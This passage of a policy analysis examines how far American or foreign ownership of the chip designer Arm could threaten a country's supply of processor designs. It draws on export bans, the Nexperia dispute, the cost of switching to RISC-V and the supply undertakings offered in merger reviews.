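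Most Chinese chip companies could only wait for the ban to end, because moving a half-finished design to another supplier's software would probably have taken longer than the ban lasted. Ning (2025), in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, quoted a manager in Shanghai who learned from a supplier that sales could resume.

The official reason does not explain the timing well. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) described the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, and Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) linked its removal to a trade agreement. If military use had been the main concern, it is hard to see why the risk became acceptable in under six weeks. This is the best evidence that Washington will use chip design tools as leverage in a trade dispute, as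 Hauser warned in 2020.

Siemens had to comply even though it is German, because its chip software business is the former American company Mentor Graphics, which it bought in 2017. The technology remained American under a European owner. By the same logic, Arm's existing British designs would not have immediately become American if Nvidia had bought them.

### What American ownership would have added

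The table compares Washington's power over Arm under its actual owner with the power it would probably have had under Nvidia.

| What Washington wants to stop | SoftBank owns Arm | Nvidia owns Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of designs from Britain | Arm stops at first, then may find a legal way to resume | Arm stops at first, and its parent has less reason to resume |
| Supply of new designs with American technology | Possible for designs above the threshold | Possible for more designs as the engineering teams merge |
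| Supply of the fastest server cores to China | Possible, and Britain can stop it too | No change |
| Manufacture of a customer's chips | Possible if the factory uses American tools | No change |

The legal difference would have been small at first. American export rules generally treat a British subsidiary of an American company as foreign, although sanctions on Iran and Cuba cover such subsidiaries.

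A president can go further, as Ronald Reagan did in June 1982 when he tried to stop Western companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. He extended American controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and even to companies with no American owner if they used American technology under licence, as the Scottish turbine maker John Brown did. The British government forbade John Brown to comply, and France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

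The difference would have grown as Nvidia decided where Arm's engineers worked. Arm says a design takes five years or more to go from first work to use in a finished product, so a core that a mixed team from Cambridge and California began in 2022 might have reached products around 2027. By the early 2030s, most new cores could have contained enough American technology to fall under American rules when exported to a restricted country, and British customers would have had fewer purely British designs to use instead.

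Under Nvidia's ownership, informal American pressure on Arm would have increased sooner. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips in China, so an official who wanted Arm to drop a customer might not need a legal order. SoftBank also has large American investments, and Arm's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 2023, although SoftBank still held about 87% of them according to Arm's accounts for March 2026. Arm is more exposed to American pressure now than it was in 2020, so a takeover by an American buyer would increase that exposure by less.

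Nvidia's ownership would therefore have affected how long a stoppage lasted more than whether it began. The added power was modest, but it could have prolonged a stoppage, and for processor designs long stoppages do the most harm. Merrow, the imaginary maker of navigation units, would hardly notice a five-month halt in support once its units were in service, but it would be in trouble if the halt lasted five years.

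### Nexperia and the shortage of physical chips

A dispute over the Dutch company Nexperia shows how much faster a shortage develops when the product is a physical chip. Nexperia makes simple components, such as the transistors that switch currents in cars. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used this law since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. It was meant to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, and it allowed normal production to continue (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

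Karremans had grounds beyond dependence. He told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own. A Dutch court suspended Zhang in October and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. The case is a good precedent for acting to protect supply without accusing anyone of spying, but it gives little support for acting before an owner has done anything.

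China responded in early October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of the company's chips. Tweede Kamer (2025), a set of written questions from Dutch MPs, cited press reports of looming shortages at European carmakers. Honda halted production at a Mexican plant before the end of October. By 10 November, *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025) described a conflict that had brought factories around the world to a standstill.

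Losing the supply of a physical part can stop a factory quickly. If a plant builds 1,000 cars a day and each needs 50 transistors of one type, a stock of a million lasts 20 working days. The plant then has to stop because it lacks a part that costs a few pence. The carmaker cannot copy a transistor, but a company with a licensed core can use the same files in as many chips as its contract allows. Design software falls between the two, because customers often rent it and may lose access when the rental ends.

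The Nexperia case also shows a weakness in Moran's test, which can miss the serious damage that a supplier with plenty of competitors can do for a few months. Several other companies make similar components, so Nexperia would probably have fallen into the same category as steel. Carmakers ran short anyway, because they have to test a new part before using it in a vehicle.

Dutch ministers issued the order to protect the availability of chips, but its immediate result was a shortage. The Netherlands suspended the order on 19 November 2025, after seven weeks. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese measures to restore supply.

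A year later Nexperia is still divided. Its Chinese arm has operated outside the group's control since October 2025, and the parent is claiming $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, the Chinese arm and Zhang, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In August 2026 Wingtech announced that a Chinese court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. The latest Dutch ruling, in November, forbids Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business and sets penalties of up to €300 million if it does, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

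Beijing could stop Nexperia's exports because the packaging plants were in China, and it could have done so even if a Dutch family had owned the company. Chinese ownership gave Beijing a reason to act, because the Netherlands had moved against a Chinese company. A reviewer who looks only at the buyer would miss the risk created by the plants' location. For a licensor such as Arm, the equivalent risk comes from the government of the country where its engineers work.

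### How likely an ally is to refuse an ally

The three American restrictions on chip design were all aimed at Chinese customers. The American government is not publicly known to have stopped the supply of processor designs to Britain or any other ally, but it has restricted allies' access to computing in other ways. In the 1960s it refused to let France's atomic energy commission buy advanced American computers because it opposed France's nuclear weapons programme. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips to most countries, including Poland and Portugal, both NATO members. Britain was among 18 countries exempt from the limits, and President Trump dropped the plan that May, before companies had to comply.

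The closest recent example is the American restriction on Anthropic's latest AI models, which worried British MPs in July 2026. Like the French computers and the AI chips, those models were among the most advanced of their kind. None of these cases involved an ordinary product that an ally had used for years, such as the small processor core in a radio.

The United States can also use access to technology to influence decisions inside an allied country. In June 2025, American officials warned that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions, according to Dutch court papers. Karremans later said there had been "absolutely no pressure from the Americans" behind his order, according to Dutch News' *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025). Even if he was right, the warning shows how an ally can attach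 conditions to supply without cutting it off.

A complete refusal would hurt the United States too. British companies make about 15% of each F-35 fighter, so cutting off their processors could delay American aircraft. Washington would have easier ways to pressure Britain, such as tariffs. Delays and conditions are more likely than a refusal, especially limits on where British companies may sell products that contain American technology.

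There are too few cases to calculate the risk of a refusal, but rough guesses can help show how much of it depends on the owner. If there is a one in 200 chance each year that Washington tries to stop Arm's supply to Britain, the chance of at least one attempt over a missile's 20-year life is about 10%. If half of these attempts would lead to a long stoppage under SoftBank and three-quarters under Nvidia, the risk of a long stoppage is about 5% with the Japanese owner and 7.5% with the American one, so the sale adds 2.5 percentage points. If the yearly chance of an attempt is one in 1,000, the sale adds only about 0.5 percentage points.

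A defence minister might think a one-in-40 risk too high for a weapon with no substitute processor, but accept a one-in-200 risk with precautions. On either guess, blocking Nvidia's takeover would have left two-thirds of the risk in place, because that much already existed under SoftBank.

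## How hard it is to move to another processor design

A long stoppage would do little harm if customers could move to another processor design before they ran short of chips or repairs. A company with an architecture licence can replace Arm's core with one of its own and keep its software, because both cores carry out the same instructions. Few companies can afford this, and those that can tend to keep their cores to themselves. NVIDIA and Arm pointed out in 2021 that Apple and Qualcomm do not license theirs to anyone else. To stop depending on Arm altogether, a company has to adopt a different instruction set, usually x86 or RISC-V.

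### What has to change

Suppose Merrow, the imaginary maker of navigation units, decides to replace its small Arm core with a RISC-V core. It has to work through several layers:

- **Chip design.** Merrow's engineers replace the core and much of what surrounds it, such as the circuits that connect it to memory. Arm sells many of those too. One company told the CMA that changing the core in a driver assistance chip would mean redesigning the whole chip, which could take several years.
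- **Operating system.** Someone has to rewrite the code that starts the processor and controls the hardware. Linux has supported RISC-V since 2018, but Merrow may use a smaller system whose supplier has no RISC-V version.
- **Compilers.** The main free compilers already produce RISC-V code. Merrow's customer may insist on a version that has passed safety checks, which narrows the choice.
- **Applications.** Most programs need only recompiling and testing. Engineers sometimes write the fastest routines directly in the processor's own commands, and those they must write again. If Merrow bought its map software from a company that has since closed, it may not have the original code at all.
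- **Safety certification.** Carmakers follow an international standard, ISO 26262, that requires evidence that electronics fail safely. Two companies told the CMA that Arm's cores were built for safety or already had the certificates carmakers want. A new core needs its own evidence, and the software needs testing again on top of it.

Some faults appear only after a move. Each instruction set has rules about the order in which one core's changes to shared memory become visible to another. Arm's rules are looser than x86's, so a program with a hidden mistake can run for years on x86 and then fail on Arm. RISC-V's usual rules are about as loose as Arm's, so Merrow avoids most of these faults.

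The CMA published no measured cost for any of these steps. One company told it how long replacing Arm's graphics and image-processing designs would take and how much it would cost, but the CMA redacted both figures as confidential. The rest of its evidence is companies saying that switching is slow and expensive. They were probably right, but many of them also opposed the merger.

### Moves that companies have made

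Apple's replacement of Intel processors in its Macs is the best-known move to Arm. Apple announced it in June 2020 and expected it to take about two years. The first Arm-based Macs went on sale that November, and Apple replaced the last Intel model in June 2023. Programs built for Intel Macs kept working through Rosetta 2, software that translates x86 instructions into Arm ones. In 2025 Apple said it would keep Rosetta for general use through macOS 27, so the whole move will have taken about seven years.

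Apple's move from Intel's x86 processors to its own Arm processors took three years, which is close to the shortest time anyone could expect for a move on this scale. Apple had been designing its own Arm cores for phones since 2012, and it controlled the computers, the operating system and the main programming tools. It also gave its processors a mode that follows x86's stricter memory rules, to help Rosetta, its software for running x86 programs. Apple kept buying Intel's processors throughout, whereas a company whose supplier had cut it off would have nothing new to sell during the move. Apple has not published what the move cost.

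In October 2025 Google reported that about 30,000 of its internal programs, including YouTube and Gmail, ran on Arm as well as x86. Its engineers spent most of their time repairing tests and the systems that assemble and release software, although they had expected trouble from differences in arithmetic and memory. Because the programs still run on x86, Google can switch back, so it depends less on either instruction set than it did when it used only one.

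Moves to RISC-V have gone furthest where nobody outside the company writes software for the processor, so customers hardly notice the change. From 2016, for example, Nvidia replaced the small control processors inside its graphics chips, which had used its own instruction set, with RISC-V cores. It expected to ship about a billion of these cores in 2024. Intel made a similar change to the small processors it offers for configurable chips, as Nvidia and Arm noted in their submission.

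Loongson, a Chinese processor company, made a harder move in 2021, when it replaced MIPS, the instruction set it had used for nearly two decades, with its own, LoongArch. Linux's developers added support for LoongArch to the standard version the following year. Loongson supplies software that translates programs written for other processors, and many of its customers are Chinese public bodies that want a domestic product even if it is slower. Its experience suggests that a determined country can have a working alternative within a few years if it can tolerate worse performance and a smaller choice of software.

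### The disagreement in 2021

Many of Arm's customers told the CMA that no other supplier offered a credible alternative, or would within five years. Almost every maker of data-centre processors that replied rated RISC-V, MIPS and the designs of IBM and Oracle as weak alternatives at best. Evidence on games consoles suggested that RISC-V was another five to ten years away, and one respondent gave the same estimate for driver assistance.

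NVIDIA and Arm answered that Arm's customers were bound to prefer Arm, since they had already chosen it. They thought the CMA should have asked whether customers could find an alternative by the time their licences ran out. Licences often allowed new designs for two to seven years. The point about surveys is fair, but the CMA had also asked about the next five years, so its evidence covers most of that period.

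NVIDIA and Arm named two rivals to Arm's designs, x86 and RISC-V. Intel had offered in March 2021 to license x86 cores to other chip designers, and NVIDIA and Arm said that every Arm customer could now use them. The CMA understood that customers would have to manufacture the chips in Intel's factories, and it doubted that many would want to rely on a competitor. For RISC-V, NVIDIA and Arm listed a series of new products and asked why "sophisticated firms are spending billions of dollars" on it if it was hopeless.

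Their own examples show how far RISC-V was behind Arm. They wrote that the P550, a core that the American company SiFive announced in June 2021, compared well with the Cortex-A75, which they called Arm's "contemporary" core. But Arm had introduced the Cortex-A75 in 2017 and had released several faster cores since. SiFive's next core, due in 2022, was supposed to come close to an Arm core from 2020. Even if SiFive's figures were accurate, RISC-V was two to four years behind on speed alone, and the software still had to be written.

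The companies were also inconsistent about switching. They argued that Arm could not threaten Intel in data centres because it was hard to leave x86, with its "one trillion lines of code", and noted that Qualcomm, Broadcom and Marvell had tried to sell Arm-based server processors and given up. Yet they argued that customers could leave Arm in cars and robots because software was easy to move. The two claims can be partly reconciled, since a robot runs one company's program and a data centre runs thousands of other people's. But one company told the CMA that carmakers and their main suppliers also had a lot of software written specifically for Arm.

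### Arm's position five years later

The five years ended in July 2026, and the customers who saw no alternative to Arm for phones and consoles were right. Almost every smartphone still uses Arm's instruction set. Google started work on a RISC-V version of Android, but in 2024 it removed RISC-V from the standard core of the system it supplies to phone makers, saying it was not ready to support a single version. Nintendo's Switch 2, released in 2025, again uses an Nvidia chip with Arm cores.

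Carmakers depended on Arm more for some chips than for others. In 2020 Arm estimated that its designs ran 80–90% of the controllers behind dashboard screens. Its share in driver assistance was much lower, at 20–30% of chips sold from 2018 to 2020, mainly because the market leader, Mobileye, used MIPS. NVIDIA and Arm presented MIPS as a strong rival, saying it was in more than 80% of cars with driver assistance. But by the time they wrote, the company behind MIPS had already announced that its next designs would follow RISC-V, which left carmakers with one fewer independent instruction set to choose from.

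RISC-V has gained support in the car industry since then. Bosch, Infineon, NXP and others set up a joint company in 2023 to promote it, and in March 2025 Infineon announced a family of RISC-V controllers for cars. These may not reach the road for several years because they need testing first, so the estimate of five to ten years looks about right.

In data centres, the forecasts made in 2020 and 2021 differed enormously. The CMA replaced some exact figures with ranges.

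| Source of the forecast | Arm's share of data-centre processors | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside analysts cited by NVIDIA and Arm | 0–5% | 2025 |
| Arm's presentation to SoftBank | 10–20% | Financial year 2024 |
| SoftBank's annual report | More than 25% | 2028 |
| The research firm Wikibon | More than 70% | 2030 |

The lowest forecast was badly wrong, since by Arm's count its designs accounted for about half of the computing power shipped to the largest cloud companies in 2025. Arm has since overtaken x86 in servers built for AI. Scott (2026) reported in *Arm Holdings (NASDAQ: ARM) Dominates AI Server Market* that the research firm IDC estimated the value of Arm-based AI servers at $53 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from less than $30 billion two quarters earlier.

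That figure exaggerates how much the servers depend on Arm. IDC counted the value of whole servers, and most of the money in an AI server goes on graphics processors, which do not use Arm's instruction set for their main work. If a $3 million rack contains $100,000 worth of Arm-based processors, IDC counts all $3 million as Arm's. Much of the growth comes from one customer, Nvidia, which pairs its graphics processors with its own Arm-based processors. Nvidia also sells versions with x86 processors. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which will make x86 processors designed to work closely with Nvidia's chips.

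The growth of Arm in data centres is nevertheless good evidence that large buyers can change instruction sets. In 2021 Nvidia used x86 processors in its British supercomputer, Cambridge-1, because no suitable Arm processor existed. Within five years Nvidia was the main reason for Arm's lead. But Amazon, Google and Nvidia switched voluntarily and had x86 to fall back on, as Apple had, so their success is weaker evidence that an army could leave Arm in a hurry.

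### Whether x86 is an alternative for a country

The CMA was right to give x86 little weight as an alternative for Arm's customers, because a company such as MediaTek that wants to design its own chips cannot normally get a licence for x86. Intel makes the processors itself even in its deal with Nvidia.

A hospital or ministry buys computers rather than designing chips. If Arm-based servers became unavailable, it could buy servers with Intel or AMD x86 processors, which probably already run most of its software. The x86 alternative therefore protects a country's computer buyers better than its chip designers. It is little help for phones, battery-powered radios and small controllers, where x86 processors use too much power or are not on sale.

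How useful x86 is also depends on what the country fears. Intel and AMD were real alternatives if British ministers worried that Nvidia would neglect Arm's server cores for commercial reasons. But both companies are American, so moving to x86 would not reduce ministers' exposure to the American government, if that was their worry. It would also fail to meet Hauser's demand for suppliers from several countries.

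### How far RISC-V has come

RISC-V reduces the risk that a foreign government will cut off access, because nobody can withdraw permission to use the standard. The foundation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American trade restrictions. A country still needs a processor core, and if it licenses one from SiFive, it depends on an American supplier for updates and fixes. It can later switch to another RISC-V supplier and keep most of its software.

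RISC-V is further behind Arm than shipment figures suggest. Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, but each of its chips contained between 10 and 40 of them, so they went into between 25 million and 100 million chips. Arm's customers shipped about 29 billion chips in the year to March 2024. Most RISC-V cores also do simple jobs, such as managing power or checking passwords, so they do not compete with the main processor in a phone.

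Fast RISC-V processors have taken years to reach buyers. SiFive announced the P550 in 2021, but developers could not easily buy a computer board with it until late 2024. RISC-V chips also supported different sets of optional commands, so a program built for one might not run on another. In October 2024 the RISC-V foundation settled on a common set, called RVA23, for processors that run ordinary operating systems. This should help a great deal, but chip designers needed time to build products that follow it.

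Large companies are investing as if they expect RISC-V to become a real alternative. In July 2025 Nvidia said it would make CUDA, the software that most AI programs for its chips rely on, work with RISC-V processors. That December Qualcomm bought Ventana, an American designer of RISC-V server cores. Qualcomm was still in court with Arm, and owning a possible replacement for Arm's designs improves its position even if it never switches.

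Merrow's small core could therefore probably move to RISC-V today, if it can get through certification. A phone maker could not yet switch without losing a lot of speed and many of its apps.

### State programmes

Several governments have decided not to wait for the market. Europe's main effort, the European Processor Initiative, began in 2018 and was meant to make Europe more independent. It is developing RISC-V accelerators, but its flagship general-purpose processor, Rhea1, depends on Arm's Neoverse V1 cores because no European core was good enough. SiPearl, the French company that designs Rhea1, finished the design in 2025, four years after Arm launched that core.

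A newer European project called DARE aims to replace Arm with RISC-V. It started in March 2025 with €240 million for its first three years, while Arm spent $857 million on research in a single recent quarter. The comparison is a little unfair because DARE benefits from a great deal of work that others do on RISC-V, but it gives an idea of how much a full replacement for Arm would cost.

India supports both Arm and RISC-V. The CMA lists its electronics ministry among the organisations adopting Arm's Neoverse cores, and in 2022 the government launched a national RISC-V programme. In December 2025 it announced DHRUV64, a RISC-V processor with two cores running at 1 GHz. That is slow compared with phones from ten years earlier, but adequate for industrial equipment and some military electronics.

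China has the strongest reason to move away from Arm, since it has already lost access to Arm's fastest server cores. The Chinese Academy of Sciences develops an open RISC-V core called XiangShan, and Alibaba began delivering a RISC-V core for servers in 2025. In March 2025, the press reported that Chinese agencies were drafting guidance to encourage RISC-V use nationwide. Yet Chinese phones, including Huawei's, still use Arm's instruction set. If China has not been able to move its phones off Arm, Britain could not make the move quickly.

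### Counting suppliers

The simplest measure of dependence is the market share of the largest suppliers. In his steel example, Moran added up the shares of the four largest exporting countries and thought the total too low to worry about, but he gave no cut-off in his 2009 summary of the argument. Under a rule of thumb usually traced to his earlier work, suppliers will struggle to act together if the four largest companies, or the four largest countries, have less than 50% of the world market.

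Processor designs fail this test in every market, because Arm, x86 and RISC-V together account for nearly all new processors, which puts the combined share of the four largest instruction sets close to 100%. The measure is less useful at that level because it does not distinguish a bad case from a much worse one. Four suppliers with 25% each have a combined share of 100%, and so do one supplier with 97% and three with 1% each. A buyer who loses a supplier in the first market still has three substantial alternatives, while a buyer who loses the main supplier in the second has almost none.

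Competition authorities often deal with this problem by using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares. The market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500 out of 10,000, and the lopsided one scores 9,412.

No index can show which suppliers to count. Qualcomm, MediaTek, Apple and Samsung all design phone processors, but all four need Arm's instruction set, so the market for phone chips is less competitive than it looks. Moran's examples also contrast competing producers with a supplier most of them share. He saw no danger in the sale of IBM's personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo, since more than a dozen producers competed for half of the market. But he thought a foreign bid for Intel, whose processors most of those producers used, should cause serious concern.

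Arm's market share depends on which processor designs are counted. According to NVIDIA and Arm's figures, Arm had 30–40% of the worldwide value of processor designs when those that companies such as Intel make for themselves are included, and 70–80% when only designs that others can license are counted. The lower figure is a better measure of dependence for a hospital that can buy an Intel server, and the higher one for a company that designs its own chips.

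### Estimating what a loss would cost

Economists have a rough way to turn a market share into a cost. Suppose a country spends a share w of its processor budget on Arm-based chips and the rest on others. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers replace one with the other. If s is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of Arm-based chips makes buyers cut the quantity they use, relative to other chips, by about 2%. If the Arm-based chips disappear, the cost of getting the same usefulness from the remaining chips rises by this factor:

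(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The formula comes from a standard model in which s stays the same whatever the prices. Set all prices at 1 to begin with, and let p be the new price of Arm-based chips. The cost of one unit of usefulness is then:

[w × p^(1 − s) + (1 − w)]^(1/(1 − s))

Losing the chips is like letting p rise without limit. If s is above 1, p^(1 − s) shrinks to zero, which leaves the simpler formula. If s is 1 or less, the cost has no limit, because buyers need at least some of the lost chips.

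| Share of spending lost (w) | Cost factor if s = 2 | Cost factor if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |

If s is 2, a country that spends £100 million a year on processors, £30 million of it on Arm-based ones, would need about £143 million after losing them. If £90 million of its spending were on Arm-based chips, it would need £1 billion. The cost rises fastest when Arm's share is already high. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the spending needed, while going from 30% to 35% raises it only from about £143 million to £154 million. Even a small supply of non-Arm processors is therefore worth a lot to a country that has almost none, which is the best economic argument for programmes like DARE and DHRUV64.

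This cost also limits what a threat can achieve. The country with £30 million at stake would rather lose its Arm-based chips than make concessions worth more than £43 million a year. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, uses this kind of reasoning to model a powerful country that threatens to cut others off from its goods or finance. The country's power depends on how much worse off the others would be if they were cut off. Economies of scale increase that power, because an industry that everyone uses keeps improving while its rivals fall behind. Arm fits this description because every program written for it makes RISC-V a slightly worse replacement.

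The three economists also warn that countries can waste a great deal if each tries to protect itself alone. RISC-V reduces that waste. When Indian engineers improve a compiler for it, European and Chinese users benefit too, which would not happen if each government invented its own instruction set, as Loongson did.

In the formula, w has to be the share of spending on everything that would become unusable without the processor. If w counted only Arm's royalty, which might be 2% of the price of a chip, the formula with s = 2 would give a cost increase of about 2%. That answer is absurd because it treats the other 98% of the chip as still usable, when the chip does not work without its processor. Neither the CMA nor Nvidia published an estimate of s, and the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

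It also treats the cost of switching as a higher price per unit, but much of that cost comes all at once. Suppose a redesign and new certification cost £30 million. A company that sells 100 million phones pays 30p per phone. Merrow, with 12,000 navigation units still to build, pays £2,500 per unit. Leaving therefore costs the most per unit for the smallest customers, which are also the ones an owner is most likely to neglect.

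The most serious omission is that s changes over time. It starts low and rises, because buyers can do very little in the first month after a loss and much more after five years. Suppose a country with w = 0.9 faces s = 2 for three years and s = 5 for the next seven. Its average cost factor over the decade is about 4.2, but that average obscures the first three years, when the country may not be able to get enough processors at any price.

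Comparing dates is more useful for a defence ministry. If Merrow needs five years to move to RISC-V and starts when the hostile owner takes over in January 2030, it finishes in January 2035, before its foundry closes the production line in 2036 but after the flaw appears in 2034. If it waits until its support ends in January 2032, it finishes in January 2037 and needs a stockpile to cover the gap after the line closes. Starting early depends on noticing the problem, and one company warned the CMA that customers might not discover that Arm was giving them worse designs until late in a chip's development, after spending most of the money.

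## Whether a ban works better than supply conditions

Merrow's long search for a replacement core would matter less if the licensor's new owner had to keep supporting the old core during that time. A government can make that a condition of approving a takeover, so a minister who thinks dependence is a security risk does not have to ban the sale. Nvidia offered Britain supply commitments, but the CMA and the minister thought them inadequate.

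### Why missed deliveries are easier to punish than leaks

If the licensor owes Merrow a security fix on 1 March and sends nothing, Merrow knows on 2 March and can complain. But if someone at the licensor shows its fault records to a foreign intelligence service, Merrow may never find out, and no court can undo the disclosure.

Suppose a government can fine the owner £20 million for breaking a promise. If the government has a 95% chance of catching a missed delivery, the expected fine is £19 million, so an owner that cares only about money will deliver unless it gains more than that by refusing. If the government has only a 5% chance of catching a leak, the expected fine is £1 million. It would have to raise the fine to £380 million to deter leaks as strongly as missed deliveries.

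The figures are invented, and they make supply promises look more effective than they are, for two reasons. First, Merrow would notice a missing fix but perhaps not a badly tested one, so a promise of quality can be almost as hard to enforce as a promise of secrecy. Second, fines achieve little if the owner's managers could go to prison at home for making the delivery.

### Nvidia's offer

In June 2021 Nvidia offered the CMA a set of undertakings, binding promises that a regulator can accept instead of opening an in-depth investigation. They would have lasted for five years after the purchase. According to the CMA, Nvidia promised to:

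- keep Arm's open licensing programme and technical support, and honour every licence for its full term;
- give all licensees the Arm technology that Nvidia itself received, and create no private version of the instruction set;
- offer early access to new technology to any licensee that wanted it;
- let customers connect Arm's cores to other companies' products without restriction;
- protect customers' confidential information;
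- appoint a monitoring trustee, an outsider who would check that Nvidia kept its word and could consult a database of its contracts.

Nvidia also promised to spend more on Arm's research in Britain, create a British team to design cores for data centres and personal computers, and keep Arm's plans for designs developed in Britain and Europe. It told the CMA that this part of the offer reflected its talks with DCMS about national security. If more of Arm's designs had originated in Britain, fewer of its products would probably have fallen under American export rules.

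NVIDIA and Arm wrote that by December Nvidia had gone further and pledged to license every processor core the merged company created, including those from Nvidia's own engineers. It had also proposed an independent company, the Arm Licensing Co., to negotiate licences, deliver designs and support customers, with Nvidia as a passive minority shareholder. The company's charter would have required it to treat customers fairly and to raise as much money as possible for Arm's research.

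### The CMA's objections

The CMA can accept promises after a first-phase review only if it has no material doubt that they will work. It generally prefers to remove the cause of a problem, for example by making a company sell a business, because promises about conduct need years of supervision. It rejected Nvidia's June offer as hard to specify and monitor, and easy to evade.

An open licence is of little use to a customer that cannot afford the fee, and the CMA doubted that anyone could write a rule to keep fees reasonable. Rivals, unlike the trustee, could not have looked at the contracts database, so they would have had no way to compare their terms with other companies'. The CMA also did not see how to hold technical support to its old standard if Nvidia could take the best staff.

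The promise of early access was easy to evade because it applied only once Arm had something to share. The CMA expected an internal stage of development before that point, in which Nvidia could steer research towards its own needs and get a head start. Confidentiality agreements had a similar gap because an engineer who had worked on a rival's product could move to another division and use the experience there.

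The trustee would have relied on customers to spend their own time and money reporting breaches, although they would have known much less than Nvidia about what its engineers were doing. The CMA also thought the five-year term "manifestly short" for products that take so long to develop, but it did not think a longer term would have made the offer acceptable.

These are convincing objections to promises that have to protect whole markets. The Arm Licensing Co. would have met some of them, because a separate company could keep customers' secrets from Nvidia and offer everyone the same terms. But it was meant to distribute designs, and NVIDIA and Arm did not suggest that it would decide which ones Arm's engineers worked on. Equal treatment would not have helped Merrow if Nvidia had stopped developing small cores, because the new company would have had no new ones to offer any customer.

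A promise written for defence could be much narrower than a promise of open licensing across data centres, cars and games consoles, which would leave far less to dispute. It could name Merrow's core and, until the end of 2044, require answers to technical questions within five working days and security fixes within 90 days, with a fine for each missed deadline. Fixes could still be poor, so the government would need an independent laboratory to test them.

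Nobody tested a promise like that in the Arm case. Once the CMA had rejected the undertakings on competition grounds, the minister had no power to accept separate ones that dealt only with security. DCMS told the companies that she had considered their commitments anyway and agreed with the NCSC that they would not "sufficiently mitigate" the security concerns. But she also noted that the companies had not formally offered any undertakings to address those concerns. Her verdict was on promises written mainly to protect competition, so it is weak evidence about supply conditions designed for the armed forces.

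### SoftBank's promises in 2016

Britain had accepted promises from Arm's previous buyer. SoftBank was the first bidder to choose to give "post-offer undertakings", a kind of binding commitment that British takeover rules introduced in January 2015, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Takeover Code* (2016). It promised to at least double Arm's British staff within five years, employ more people abroad, and keep the headquarters in Cambridge for five years. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* puts the target at 3,498 or more British employees by autumn 2021, with technical staff remaining at 76.7% of the workforce. Conventus Law (2016) noted that the promises had no qualifications or conditions.

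SoftBank met the jobs target, though much of the hiring came late. Arm had close to 3,000 British employees in September 2020 (Kahn, 2020, *Why Nvidia’s purchase of Arm worries the U.K. tech sector*) and more than 3,500 in 2021. By October 2022 it had cut about 700 of those jobs (UKTN, 2022, *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge*). The cuts broke no promise, because SoftBank's guarantee on employee numbers had ended after five years.

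None of the binding promises dealt with supply. The closest was a statement in the offer that SoftBank "intends" to preserve Arm's "partnership-based business model". Under the takeover rules, a bidder must have reasonable grounds for such a statement, and people may expect it to follow the plan for 12 months, but nobody can force it to. SoftBank was therefore free to sell control of Arm's Chinese licensing business in 2018, and it could have disbanded the team behind any core.

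Kahn thought the jobs promise was part of the reason SoftBank avoided a government review. If so, Britain accepted a temporary guarantee of about 1,750 jobs and gave up its best chance to ask for supply guarantees. Still, the episode suggests that companies keep promises that anyone can check by counting. A supply promise with dates and quantities might work as well, provided it lasts as long as the equipment that depends on the supply.

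### China's supply conditions

China has asked chip companies for supply commitments, which Britain did not ask of SoftBank. In April 2020 China's market regulator approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects the processors in a data centre. The review took almost a year, and the regulator put Nvidia's share of China's market for graphics processors at more than 95%, according to Caixin Global (2020).

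The regulator imposed seven conditions and kept two secret. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026) summarises the public ones. Nvidia had to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, could not force customers to buy the two companies' products together, and had to keep those products working with other companies' equipment. It also had to protect other manufacturers' information and keep Mellanox's commitments on open-source software. Calcalist adds that customers had to be able to buy up to a year's inventory.

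Unlike the undertakings Nvidia offered Britain, the Mellanox conditions do not expire automatically. Nvidia could ask for their removal from April 2026, but they remain binding until the regulator agrees to remove them (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*).

In 2022 the American government banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. According to Techzine's *Nvidia suspected of violating terms of Mellanox acquisition*, this stopped Nvidia from keeping its promise to supply such chips. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). Nvidia says the finding concerns its compliance with American export controls. The regulator has not published a final decision.

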